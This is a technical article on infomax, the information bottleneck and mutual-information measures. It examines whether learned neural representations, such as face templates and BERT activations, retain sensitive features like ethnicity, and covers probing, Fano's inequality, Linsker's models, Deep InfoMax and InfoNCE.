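# Infomax and the information bottleneck: do learned representations keep features a developer meant to suppress?

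## Mutual information and what it means to suppress a feature

Infomax, which Ralph Linsker proposed in 1987–88, is the principle of training each layer of a neural network so that its output carries as much information as possible about its input. In 2000, Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck, a nearly opposite principle that keeps only the information a chosen task needs. Both apply to representations, the internal activations that a network computes from an input, and both use Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of information.

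Developers sometimes want a network not to keep certain information. For example, they may not want race to be readable from the data a face recognition system stores, or they may want a language model to hold no knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Neither infomax nor the information bottleneck, as stated, includes a requirement to leave out a particular feature. Does a representation learned under either principle keep the unwanted feature, and how would the objective have to change to prevent that?

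A face recognition system stores a vector of numbers, called a template, for each enrolled person and compares new photographs with it. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict ethnicity from the templates of a network that had been trained only to tell people apart. On people not used to train the classifiers, the best one sorted faces into four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian) with 90.0% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group, compared with 25% for guessing. A thief with a copy of the templates could infer ethnic origin in the same way, and European data protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data.

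Those templates clearly contain information about race. But removing it can mean meeting any of several conditions, and a method can meet one while failing another completely. Distinguishing these conditions requires a little information theory.

### Measuring what a representation holds

The smallest example that shows the problem has an input of three bits, X = (Y, S, N). Y is the task label, which the representation should help to predict. S is the sensitive feature, which the developer wants hidden. N is an irrelevant feature, such as the wallpaper behind a face. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In case A, all three bits are independent. In case B, S equals Y 90% of the time, whichever value Y takes, and N is independent of both.

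**Entropy**, H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), is the average uncertainty about A in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits. In case A the input therefore has H(X) = 3 bits. In case B, Y contributes 1 bit, S adds only 0.469 bits once Y is known, and N adds 1 bit, so H(X) = 2.469 bits.

**Mutual information**, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. In case A, I(Y;S) = 0. In case B, it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Mutual information is symmetric. It is zero only if the two variables are independent, so it is a stricter test than a correlation coefficient, which can be zero even when the variables depend on each other.

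**Conditional mutual information**, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), is the information B adds about A for someone who already knows C. It can be smaller than the unconditional mutual information. In case B, the whole input carries 1 bit about S but adds only 0.469 bits for someone who knows Y. It can also be larger. Suppose the encoder, the part of the network that computes the representation Z, outputs a single bit that is 1 when S and N differ and 0 when they agree. That bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever S is, so I(Z;S) = 0. Yet anyone who knows N can work out S from it, so I(Z;S|N) = 1 bit. A representation that reveals nothing about S on its own may therefore reveal S when combined with a second database.

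In one collection of face photographs, race and gender are almost unrelated (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1), which is close to case A. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network on those photographs to predict only gender, yet an attacker could correctly infer a person's race from its last layer 62.18% of the time, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common group. Face recognition is an extreme version of case B. Y is the person's identity, so if each person has one ethnicity label, S is a function of Y. Öztürk and colleagues prove that a template which always identifies the person cannot be independent of that label, so removing ethnicity must reduce recognition accuracy.

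The encoder has access to Y and S only through the input X. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines a representation Z as a stochastic function of X, so Z depends only on X and any noise the encoder adds. This is usually written as the chain (Y,S) → X → Z. The chain implies the **data processing inequality**, I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;S), which means that processing can lose information about S but cannot add any.

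Leaving the three-bit example aside, suppose a photograph shows S with a 10% chance of error, so that I(X;S) = 0.531 bits, and the encoder then flips the result 10% of the time. Some flips correct earlier errors, so the overall error rate is 18% and I(Z;S) is 0.320 bits. The encoder has lost 0.211 bits, which no later computation on Z can recover. In the three-bit example, the input contains S outright, so I(X;S) = 1 bit, and the **leakage** I(Z;S) can be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, depending on the objective.

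### Carried, readable, used

When someone reports that a feature is still present, they may mean that the representation Z carries information about the feature, that a particular decoder can extract the feature from Z, or that the model's output depends on the feature.

A representation Z carries a feature S if I(Z;S) is above zero. Reducing it to zero gives a developer the strongest possible guarantee, because by the data processing inequality no reader, however powerful, can then learn anything about S from Z alone, and no output computed from Z alone varies with S. Almost every representation fails this test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that the internal vectors of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the original sentence does.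 The argument needs only the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same vectors. Under that assumption, the mapping has an inverse and loses no information, so by this standard BERT suppresses no feature of its input.

But nobody has that inverse, and a definition of leakage that ignores this will not tell a developer much about what a real attacker could recover. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. Intercepted ciphertext has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader without the key or the computing power.

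Whether S is *readable* from Z depends on the predictor used to read it. Xu and colleagues fix a class V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define the **usable information** as I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z). Here H_V(S|Z) is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees Z, and H_V(S) is the same without Z. With no restriction on V, usable information equals mutual information, but with a restriction it can be far lower. Suppose the encoder in the three-bit example outputs two bits, N and the bit that marks whether S and N differ. Together they determine S, so leakage is the full 1 bit. The best logistic regression on those two bits gives them zero weight and predicts 50–50 every time, so the usable information for logistic regression is zero. A network with one hidden layer can recover S perfectly from the same two bits.

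Usable information also violates the data processing inequality, because decryption increases it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is no contradiction, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. This makes suppression harder. An encoder can never add information about race beyond what the photograph contains, but it can turn a pattern spread over thousands of pixels into something a very simple classifier can detect.

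In practice, researchers measure readability with **probes**. They freeze the network, run it on examples with known values of S, train a small model to predict S from Z, and measure that model's average log-loss on examples it has not seen. Apart from sampling error, this loss cannot fall below H(S|Z), so H(S) minus the loss is a lower bound on I(Z;S). If S is a fair bit and the probe's loss is 0.6 bits, Z contains at least 0.4 bits of information about S.

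Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a researcher should always use the best probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. Researchers had generally favoured simple probes, fearing that a powerful one would learn the task by itself instead of extracting the answer from the representation. Pimentel and colleagues are right if the goal is to measure how much information Z carries, but a linear probe is the correct instrument for measuring what an attacker with a linear classifier would get.

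**Fano's inequality** turns accuracy into information. If S has M possible values and a reader guesses wrong with probability e, then

H(S|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For a two-valued feature the last term vanishes. Suppose S is a fair bit and leakage is 0.531 bits. Then 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, and no reader, however clever, can be wrong less than 10% of the time. It works in the other direction too: a reader who is right 90% of the time proves that leakage is at least 0.531 bits. Applied to the face templates, with the four groups weighted equally, an accuracy of 90.0% means that the templates carry at least 1.37 of the 2 bits there are to know. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a shorter form for M equally likely values,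 e ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M in bits. It is handy when M is large. With M = 2 it says only that the error rate is at least some number no greater than zero, so it is no help with a yes-or-no feature.

All these bounds are one-sided, so a probe that beats chance proves that the feature is present, but a probe at chance proves very little. Öztürk and colleagues give an example using LEACE, a method that erases a feature from templates so that no linear classifier can recover it. The erasure reduced a linear attacker's balanced accuracy on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, which is about chance, but a neural network with four hidden layers scored 95.8% before the erasure and 96.0% after it. Training against a neural network instead does not solve this problem. On three datasets common in fairness research, Xu and colleagues found that features trained to hide information from one class of neural network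 leaked it to others.

A probe's success also doesn't show which information it used. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may rely on the identity of the words and get the category as a by-product. Case B has the same ambiguity, since a probe can predict S with 90% accuracy from a representation that holds only Y. The definition of leakage counts this as 0.531 bits. Whether the representation holds S itself or only Y wouldn't matter to someone stealing the information, but it would matter to a developer trying to find out what went wrong in training.

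A feature is *used* if the model's output depends on it. Testing this requires an intervention, because probes cannot establish it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a linear probe on BERT could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85.12% of the time, against 59.25% for always giving the more common answer. The researchers then deleted the directions that linear probes relied on, repeating the step until no linear probe did better than the more common answer, and had BERT predict words from what was left. Its accuracy went from 94.00% to 94.21%, so the information had been present but the model's final step did not use it. Deleting fine-grained part of speech, by contrast, cut accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%. Some of that drop reflects general damage to the representation, since deleting the same number of random directions (585) lowered accuracy to 56.47%.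 This kind of erasure is linear, like LEACE, so a nonlinear trace of the phrase boundaries may well have survived it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between what a probe can decode and what affects the answer in an image model that counts objects. They used activation patching, which means they ran the model on two images, copied one internal activation from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches that contained objects, but copying those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the same probe did poorly, but copying a single object's activation could change the answer from 1 to 2.

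The middle-layer result gives reason to doubt that a failed probe proves a feature is unused. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use information on which a probe scores at random. This seems too quick, because if several nonlinear layers follow, they may extract information that the probe misses. Huang and Chang do not quite prove this, because their probe was weak but not at chance, and because patching shows that an activation matters without showing what information it carries.

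Which condition a developer should care about depends on the harm. If the worry is that a system treats people differently by race, the question is whether its output uses race. But if a database could be stolen, or outsiders can inspect a model's internals, a feature the model ignores is as exposed as one it relies on. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take both images and text by asking for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was in a picture. The answer conveys at most one bit, but the internal activations behind it revealed almost everything else the team tested for, including the colours and number of the other objects in the scene. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) reports a similar gap in language models altered to forget part of their training data.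 Tests of the output suggested success, but a linear probe could still tell which texts the models were supposed to have forgotten.

### Four objectives

A developer choosing an objective for the encoder must decide whether to keep everything about the input or only what the task needs, and whether to name a feature S and penalise its presence in the representation Z. Infomax and the information bottleneck name no feature. The privacy funnel keeps as much of the input as possible while holding leakage about S below a limit. Song and Shmatikov describe the remaining combination as a way to censor a representation. It keeps what the task needs, compresses the rest, and adds a penalty for every bit about S. In the table, β and λ are weights that the developer sets. A larger β gives more importance to the task, and a larger λ gives more importance to the exclusion. Both methods that exclude S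 limit I(Z;S), the information Z carries about S, which is hard to estimate for a real network. Most experiments instead report what a chosen probe could read.

| | No feature named | Sensitive feature S excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep everything** | Infomax: maximise I(X;Z), under given constraints and noise | Privacy funnel: maximise I(X;Z) while I(Z;S) stays below a limit |
| **Keep only the task** | Information bottleneck: minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) | Bottleneck with an exclusion: minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) + λ I(Z;S) |

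## Linsker's infomax principle and the features it keeps

Ralph Linsker, a researcher at IBM, arrived at infomax while trying to explain the visual system. Early in the visual pathway of cats and monkeys, some cells respond to contrast between a small spot and its surroundings. Further along, other cells respond to an edge or bar at one angle. In macaques, these edge-detecting cells are present at birth, before the animal has seen any edges. Linsker simulated a network with several layers and fed it only random activity. Spot detectors appeared in earlier layers and edge detectors in later ones, although nothing in the design favoured edges.

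The connections in the simulation changed by a **Hebbian rule**, which strengthens a connection when the cells at its two ends tend to be active together. In *Perceptual Neural Organization*, Linsker (1990) explains why such a simple rule would build feature detectors by comparing a cell to a committee whose recommendation is a weighted average of its members' opinions. Members who usually agree with the committee gain voting strength, and members who disagree lose it. Eventually the powerful members mostly agree with one another, so the recommendations are strong in one direction or the other. Similarly, a cell's output comes to vary as widely as the limits on its connections allow. Erkki Oja had already shown that one version of the rule makes a cell compute the first **principal component** of its inputs, the direction along which they vary most.

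Linsker found that under certain conditions the output of such a cell also conveys the maximum amount of information about its inputs. He then turned this finding about single cells into a principle for whole layers. Linsker, in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*, proposed in 1987 that the connections between two layers should develop so that the output conveys as much information as possible about the input, subject to constraints and in the presence of processing noise. The constraints might limit how far connections reach or what each cell can compute. With X for the input and Z for the output, the quantity to maximise is Shannon's information rate, which is the mutual information per input:

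I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

The network cannot change H(X), so maximising the rate means minimising the uncertainty about the input that remains once the output is known. The rate also equals H(Z) − H(Z|X), which suggests making the outputs as varied as possible overall while keeping the output for any given input nearly the same every time.

In simple models the principle reproduces several features of early vision, though Linsker warned that this does not show that nature uses it. Some supporting evidence comes from flies. If noise is negligible, a cell conveys the most information when it uses all its response levels equally often, so its ideal response curve can be calculated from the distribution of its inputs. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes how Simon Laughlin derived that curve in 1981 from the contrasts in a blowfly's natural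 surroundings. Cells in the fly's eye matched it well, with no free parameters. This is good evidence about one type of cell near the start of the visual system, but much weaker evidence about deeper layers.

### Without limits, nothing is suppressed

If the input X has finitely many possible values and the encoder has no noise and no limit on its size, infomax suppresses no features. The rate I(X;Z) equals H(X) − H(X|Z), so it cannot exceed H(X), and it reaches H(X) only if H(X|Z) = 0, which means that some function recovers X from Z. Every optimal encoder is therefore invertible in this sense.

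Now let S be any feature. The encoder computes Z from X, so the data processing inequality gives I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;S). A decoder could compute X from Z, so the same inequality also gives I(X;S) ≤ I(Z;S). Both can hold only if

I(Z;S) = I(X;S).

This proof holds whatever S is, so it covers features nobody has thought to name. In the three-bit example, unconstrained infomax keeps all 3 bits of the input in case A and all 2.469 bits in case B. Leakage is the full 1 bit in both cases, despite the correlation between S and Y in case B. Pimentel and colleagues used the same kind of argument for BERT, and it applies to any language model that never maps two different texts to the same activations.

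Unconstrained infomax also doesn't determine how the information is encoded. In case A, an encoder that copies Y, S and N scores 3 bits. An encoder that replaces S with a bit marking whether S and N differ also scores 3 bits, but logistic regression can't recover S from its output. A developer therefore can't rely on infomax to make a feature hard or easy to read.

Limiting the size of the output changes this little. Suppose the encoder may output only two bits, still without noise. In case A, any two of the three input bits are equally good. In case B, Y and S together carry only 1.469 bits because they overlap, while either one paired with N, the wallpaper, carries 2. So the best two-bit encoders all keep some information about the wallpaper, and keeping Y with it scores exactly as well as keeping S with it. The developer would care which of these training found, because keeping Y and N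 leaks only 0.531 bits about S, through its correlation with Y, while keeping S and N leaks the full bit.

An older theory of perception had already treated reversible codes as an ideal. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, explored **redundancy reduction** as a purpose of sensory processing. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a raw image contains repetition, which an efficient code removes. In the noise-free version, as Linsker describes it, the code is more compact than the input but can still regenerate it completely. So if a thousand pixels all indicate a person's race, an ideal code of this kind still records race, only more compactly.

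In the mid-1990s Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski connected this idea to infomax in *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation*. They considered a noiseless network whose output units squash their inputs into the range from 0 to 1. Without noise, the term H(Z|X) does not change with the weights, so maximising information means maximising H(Z), the variety of the outputs. The best weights tend to spread each unit's output evenly over its range and keep the units from duplicating one another. To test this, they combined five speech recordings into five incomprehensible mixtures and trained the network on the mixtures alone. On average, 95% of each unit's output came from a single recording, a different one for each unit, and the interference from the other four was inaudible.

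If one of those recordings had been a voice the developer wanted to leave out, the network would have separated it cleanly onto its own output. Suppression would have failed completely, but the developer could easily have deleted the voice by switching off that output. The method relies on sources that are statistically independent and mixed by simple addition, and race in a face photograph is unlikely to meet either condition.

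### One noisy unit keeps the strongest signal

Once there is noise and the layer is small, the encoder has to lose something. The simplest case with an exact solution is a single linear unit. Let the input X be a vector of Gaussian variables with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The unit outputs Z = wᵀX + noise, where w is the vector of weights and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The variance of the output is then wᵀΣw + σ². A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πev), and for someone who knows the input, only the noise is still uncertain. So

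I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(2πe(wᵀΣw + σ²)) − ½ log₂(2πeσ²) = ½ log₂(1 + wᵀΣw/σ²).

Choe (2008) derives the same result in the lecture slides *Haykin Chapter 10*, expressing it as half the logarithm of the ratio of output variance to noise variance.

If the weights can grow without limit, so can the information, because a large enough signal drowns out any noise. Linsker, in *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, therefore fixes the length of the weight vector w at 1. He concedes that this constraint is "quite arbitrary", but shows that it becomes unnecessary if the noise enters on each input line, because larger weights then amplify the noise along with the signal and add no information.

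Only the direction of w remains to choose. The covariance matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … is the variance of the input along one of them. If w has coordinates a₁, a₂, … along the eigenvectors, then

wᵀΣw = a₁²λ₁ + a₂²λ₂ + …

Because w has length 1, the squares add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when all the weight falls on λ₁. The best unit therefore measures its input along the direction of greatest variance, which is the principal component that Oja's Hebbian cell computes.

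Suppose the input consists of a sensitive component S with variance 9 and an independent task component Y with variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. A unit that reads S carries ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits, while a unit that reads Y carries ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. Infomax selects the unit that reads S, and its output contains nothing about the task. A unit that gives both components equal weight would not help much. It carries 1.29 bits about the whole input but, taken separately, 1 bit about S and only 0.06 bits about Y, because the strong component acts as noise on the weak one.

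With 1.66 bits, an attacker can estimate S with a typical error of 0.95 instead of 3. The infomax unit is also the best one for reconstructing the whole input, a property that Linsker had found for suitable Hebbian cells. The expected squared error of the best reconstruction, summed over both components, falls from 10 without the output to 1.9 with it. If the unit read Y instead, the error would be 9.5. Optimising for accurate reconstruction is useful for perception but risky for a database that someone might steal.

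If we swap the variances, so that Y has variance 9 and S has variance 1, the best unit encodes Y and leakage about S is exactly zero. Infomax then drops the sensitive feature, although no one specified that it should be removed.

However, this protection depends on S and Y being independent. If their correlation is 0.8, the direction of greatest variance tilts towards S and the unit leaks 0.71 bits about it. Even a unit that received only Y as input would leak 0.62 bits, because Y predicts S.

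It also depends on the scale of the inputs. In the original example, where S is the strong component, suppose a preprocessing step divides S by ten. Its variance falls from 9 to 0.09, and the best unit switches to Y, even though the step is reversible and so leaves the input with as much information about S as before. If the developer instead rescales every component to variance 1, as is common, S and Y tie. Invertible rescaling doesn't change mutual information, but it does change the effect of the limit on the weights, and in this model that limit and the noise determine which component the unit keeps.

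When the noise differs between inputs, infomax selects by the ratio of signal to noise. If the line that carries S has noise of variance 18 and the line that carries Y has noise of variance 1, the best unit reads Y even though S varies more. Linsker's general rule is that infomax selects the attributes with the "largest variance relative to the variance induced by noise", and the others are "lost in the noise".

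### Several units: redundancy and diversity

With two units, each adding its own noise, there is a new choice. Both units can read S, so that anyone who sees the two outputs can average out some of the noise. This is **redundancy**. Or the units can divide the input between them and cover Y as well, which is **diversity**. For independent components with variances λₖ, the information rate is the sum of the terms ½ log₂(1 + λₖzₖ/σ²), where zₖ is the total squared weight that all the units together place on component k. Each unit's weights have length 1, so the zₖ add up to the number of units. Linsker works out the best allocation for a layer with as many outputs as inputs, and the same formula holds for the two units here:

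zₖ = max(c − σ²/λₖ, 0),

where the constant c makes the weights add up correctly. Engineers know this as water-filling. Picture a vessel whose floor, at each component, has a height of σ²/λₖ, the ratio of noise to signal. Pour in a fixed amount of water, and the depth at each point is the weight that the component receives. Where the floor rises above the water level, the component stays dry and gets no weight at all.

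For two units, with variance 9 for S and 1 for Y, the formula gives the following.

| Noise variance | Weight on S | Weight on Y | Bits about S | Bits about Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 3.28 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.56 | 1.90 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.23 | 0 |

At low noise, the units divide their weight almost equally between the sensitive feature S and the task feature Y. As the noise rises, they shift weight towards S, and above a noise variance of 2.25 they give Y no weight. So adding noise to a layer like this and retraining it is a poor way to hide a strong sensitive feature. Raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 lowers leakage from 1.90 bits to 1.23, but it removes all the information about the task.

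A weak sensitive feature has the opposite problem. If S and Y are swapped in the table, S is completely suppressed at a noise variance of 4, but at 0.1 the layer carries 1.70 bits about it. That is more than the single unit carried about the strong component in the earlier example. Adding units has a similar effect. At a noise variance of 4, two or three units give the weak component no weight, but four units give it some. A sensitive feature that one encoder drops may therefore be kept by a larger or less noisy version of the same network, trained on the same data with the same objective.

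Linsker gives a bigger example, with 64 input cells in a ring, 64 output cells and a noise variance of 1. Nearby inputs are strongly correlated, so most of the variance lies in patterns that change slowly around the ring. The best weights are between 3.4 and 5.4 for the 13 slowest of the 64 frequency components and exactly zero for the other 51. Such a layer would lose a sensitive feature visible only in fine texture but keep one visible in broad shading.

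One of Linsker's examples uses features that a person would recognise, the position and angle of a fuzzy bar. The bar varies in both and feeds a row of output cells whose activity spills over to their neighbours at random. When the activity spills over a wide range, the best mapping records the bar's position and ignores its angle. As the range narrows, the cells begin to respond to angle as well. Position comes first only because the model has many more distinguishable positions than angles. If it had many more distinguishable angles than positions, the layer would record angle first.

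Barlow's idea also needs qualifying because redundancy is useful when there is noise. When Linsker increased the noise in a model that favoured short connections, each cell responded to a wider area of input, and neighbouring cells overlapped more. Doi and Lewicki explain that removing redundancy cannot be the only goal of a noisy code, because redundancy makes it possible to reduce the effects of the noise. In *Diversity of efficient coding solutions for a population of noisy linear neurons*, Doi compares two populations of neurons that differ only in their output noise, and the optimal code for the noisier population is more redundant. A strong feature in a noisy layer is therefore likely to be present in many units, so a developer who wanted to suppress it would not remove it by deleting one unit.

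All these results assume a limit on the weights or noise on the input lines. Linsker's *Deriving Receptive Fields Using An Optimal Encoding Criterion* instead limits how much each output may vary, as a real cell's maximum firing rate would. When the inputs have little noise, the best filters "whiten" the signal, amplifying weak frequencies until every frequency is equally strong in the output. A faint feature can then come out as prominent as any other, if noise hasn't hidden it in the input. So a feature's raw size is a poor guide to whether infomax will keep it, and a developer would have to know how noisy the input is and which limit applies.

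In the same paper, Linsker points out that very different sets of filters can satisfy the infomax criterion equally well when the network is linear. With a slight nonlinearity, the criterion favours outputs in which a few units respond strongly to each input. This may well make some features easier to read, although Linsker did not test that.

### Choosing what to discard

To generalise, a perceptual system has to treat some different inputs as the same, which discards information about them. In 1970 the neuroscientist David Marr asked why a system should discard some information rather than other information, a question that applies to all of these models. His answer, as Linsker reports it, was that the loss should not impair the system's ability to detect a certain class of useful features. Infomax uses a simpler criterion, under which two inputs count as similar if noise prevents the network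 from reliably telling them apart.

Infomax ranks features by the strength of their signal relative to the noise, regardless of whether the developer needs a feature or has forbidden it. Bright wallpaper behind a face can outrank a faint sign of the person's identity, and race can rank above or below either, depending on the lighting and the camera. How often a feature varies also matters. A yes-or-no property that holds for 1% of inputs has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, so keeping it can add at most that much to the objective, however dangerous the property is. A layer short of capacity might therefore drop it, while a layer with capacity to spare would keep it.

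*Local Synaptic Learning Rules Suffice to Maximize Mutual Information* (Linsker, 1992) describes how to train a linear network without labels when its signals and noise are Gaussian. The connections from input to output change by a Hebbian rule when the network receives signal and noise together, and by the opposite rule when it receives noise alone. Repeating the two steps increases the mutual information between input and output. Modern networks use neural estimators of mutual information instead, but the basic objective still requires no labels, so the training data doesn't identify which features are sensitive.

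Linsker suggested extending the principle by replacing noise with another criterion of similarity, which might make generalisations easier to learn. A developer who wanted to suppress race could treat two photographs as similar if they differed only in race. But the developer would have to supply that criterion, because infomax cannot derive it from the photographs.

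## How infomax is trained in modern networks

Linsker could find exact solutions for his examples because the signals were Gaussian. For photographs and sentences, the entropy has no simple formula. I(X;Z) is the average of log₂[p(z|x)/p(z)], where p(z) is the probability of a code z across all possible inputs. To compute p(z), a developer would need the probability of every possible photograph, but has only a sample. Counting how often each code appears in the sample doesn't help, because a large network gives almost every photograph a different code.

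Collecting more data barely raises the amount of mutual information that can be certified. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that a method giving a reliable lower bound for any distribution can almost never report more than 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples, where a nat is 1.44 bits. A million samples can therefore certify about 47 bits. An image may contain thousands of bits, and certifying even 1,000 would take about 10¹⁴⁹ samples. Leakage of a yes-or-no feature is easier to measure because it never exceeds 1 bit. So a developer can use a probe to show that an encoder reveals a feature, but cannot check whether the encoder has maximised I(X;Z).

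Researchers therefore train encoders on substitute objectives. An older one is reconstruction, in which a decoder predicts the input from the code. The decoder's average log-loss gives a lower bound on I(X;Z), just as a probe's loss does for leakage. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that it is hard to build a decoder for something as detailed as video. In 2018 two groups replaced the decoder with a classifier, which only has to match codes to inputs.

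### Deep InfoMax

Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) introduced a version of infomax called Deep InfoMax in *Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization*. The encoder turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch, then summarises the grid in a single vector of 64 numbers, called the code. A second network, the critic, scores pairs, each made of a code and a grid. The code and grid come from the same image in some pairs and from different images in others. Training adjusts the critic to score the same-image pairs higher, and adjusts the encoder to make that easier. The critic can do better than chance only if the code carries information about its image.

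For this global objective, Hjelm and colleagues tried several formulas for turning the scores into a loss. One of them, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, does not estimate mutual information exactly, but it made training more stable. They accepted the inexact estimate because they wanted to increase the information and did not need its precise value.

In the local objective, the critic compares the code with one patch at a time, and training maximises the average over all patches. A feature visible in every patch raises every term of that average, so a code with limited capacity should favour it over a detail that appears in only one patch. In a photograph of a face, skin tone and lighting affect many patches and a mole affects one, so the local objective should favour skin tone over the mole. An optional third term in the training objective pushes the codes towards a chosen distribution,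 such as a uniform one.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier reading the 64-number code reached 43.17% accuracy after global training and 69.13% after the best version of local training. A network trained directly on the labels reached 75.39%. Codes with more information were not always more useful, however. When Hjelm and colleagues combined the global and local objectives, their estimate of I(X;Z) was 101.65, the highest of all the models they compared, but a linear classifier on the code reached only 18.63% accuracy. With the local objective alone, the estimate was 45.09 and the accuracy was 49.62%.

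Those estimates are rough and far above what anyone could certify with a dataset of this size. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, found that neural estimators can violate the data processing inequality. The variance of the type of estimator used here can also grow exponentially with the true mutual information. However, a separate test supports the same conclusion, since a decoder reconstructed images better from the combined code than from the local one.

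### InfoNCE and its ceiling

The other 2018 method has become the more common. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained a network on short stretches of speech and other data to recognise what comes next. The network computes a code c from the context. It then has to pick the true continuation x⁺ out of N candidates, the other N − 1 of which are random samples called negatives. If f(x,c) is the positive score it gives to a candidate, the loss, which they named **InfoNCE**, is

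L = −E[log₂ (f(x⁺,c) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ,c))].

The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. The best possible score is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), which is how many times likelier the context makes that candidate. The loss gives a bound on the information that context and continuation share:

I(x;c) ≥ log₂ N − L.

A network that can't distinguish between the candidates assigns each a probability of 1/N, so its loss is log₂ N and the bound is zero. If it always assigns the correct candidate a probability of 1, the loss falls to zero and the bound reaches its maximum of log₂ N. With N = 256, that maximum is 8 bits, and a loss of 3 bits would show that at least 5 bits are shared. The original derivation relied on an approximation, and Poole and colleagues gave the first full proof.

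Doubling the number of candidates raises the ceiling by only 1 bit. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that natural images probably share more information than any practical ceiling. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bound also underestimates shared information that doesn't exceed the ceiling. For example, suppose context and continuation share exactly 8 bits, with all 256 values equally likely, and there are N = 256 candidates. On average, about one wrong candidate matches by chance, so even a perfect critic reaches only about 7.2 bits.

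A low ceiling on the mutual information estimate need not ruin training, which requires only the direction in which to change the weights. *Mutual Information Gradient Estimation for Representation Learning* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) estimates that direction without estimating the information itself. InfoNCE is also relevant beyond images and sound, since *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) relates it to cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

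### What two views share

Contrastive learning on images usually applies InfoNCE to two altered copies of one image, called views. The aim is to maximise I(Z₁;Z₂), where Z₁ and Z₂ are the codes of the two views. By the data processing inequality, this is never more than I(X;Z₁,Z₂), the information that the two codes together carry about the original image. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes it as a lower bound on the infomax objective. But the two objectives have different optima, because a feature raises I(Z₁;Z₂) only if both views contain it. *Poly-View Contrastive Learning* (2024) states the underlying assumption that the views share whatever information the developer wants the model to learn.

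In the three-bit example, X = (Y, S, N), suppose each view keeps the task label Y and the sensitive feature S but replaces N, the wallpaper, with a fresh coin flip. In case A, where the bits are independent, the views share 2 bits. An encoder that copies Y and S reaches the maximum. Copying N as well adds nothing, whereas under infomax proper it would add one bit.

A short proof shows which features an optimal encoder must keep. Let C be everything the alterations preserve, and suppose the rest of each view is random and independent of the other view once C is known. Then Z₁ and Z₂ are related only through C, so

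I(Z₁;Z₂) ≤ I(Z₁;C) ≤ H(C).

If training reaches the maximum, H(C), then I(Z₁;C) = H(C), so some function recovers C from Z₁, as with unconstrained infomax. Every optimal encoder therefore keeps every feature that the alterations preserve, including S if they preserve it.

A speaker's voice, for example, barely changes from one moment to the next, so it helps a network identify the true continuation of a recording. van den Oord and colleagues trained their network without speaker labels. A linear classifier using the network's representation could still identify the speaker, out of 251 people, with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 1.87% for an untrained network. A linear classifier could also identify the speech sound, out of 41, with 64.6% accuracy. A developer who wanted the representation to keep only the words would also have got the speaker's identity.

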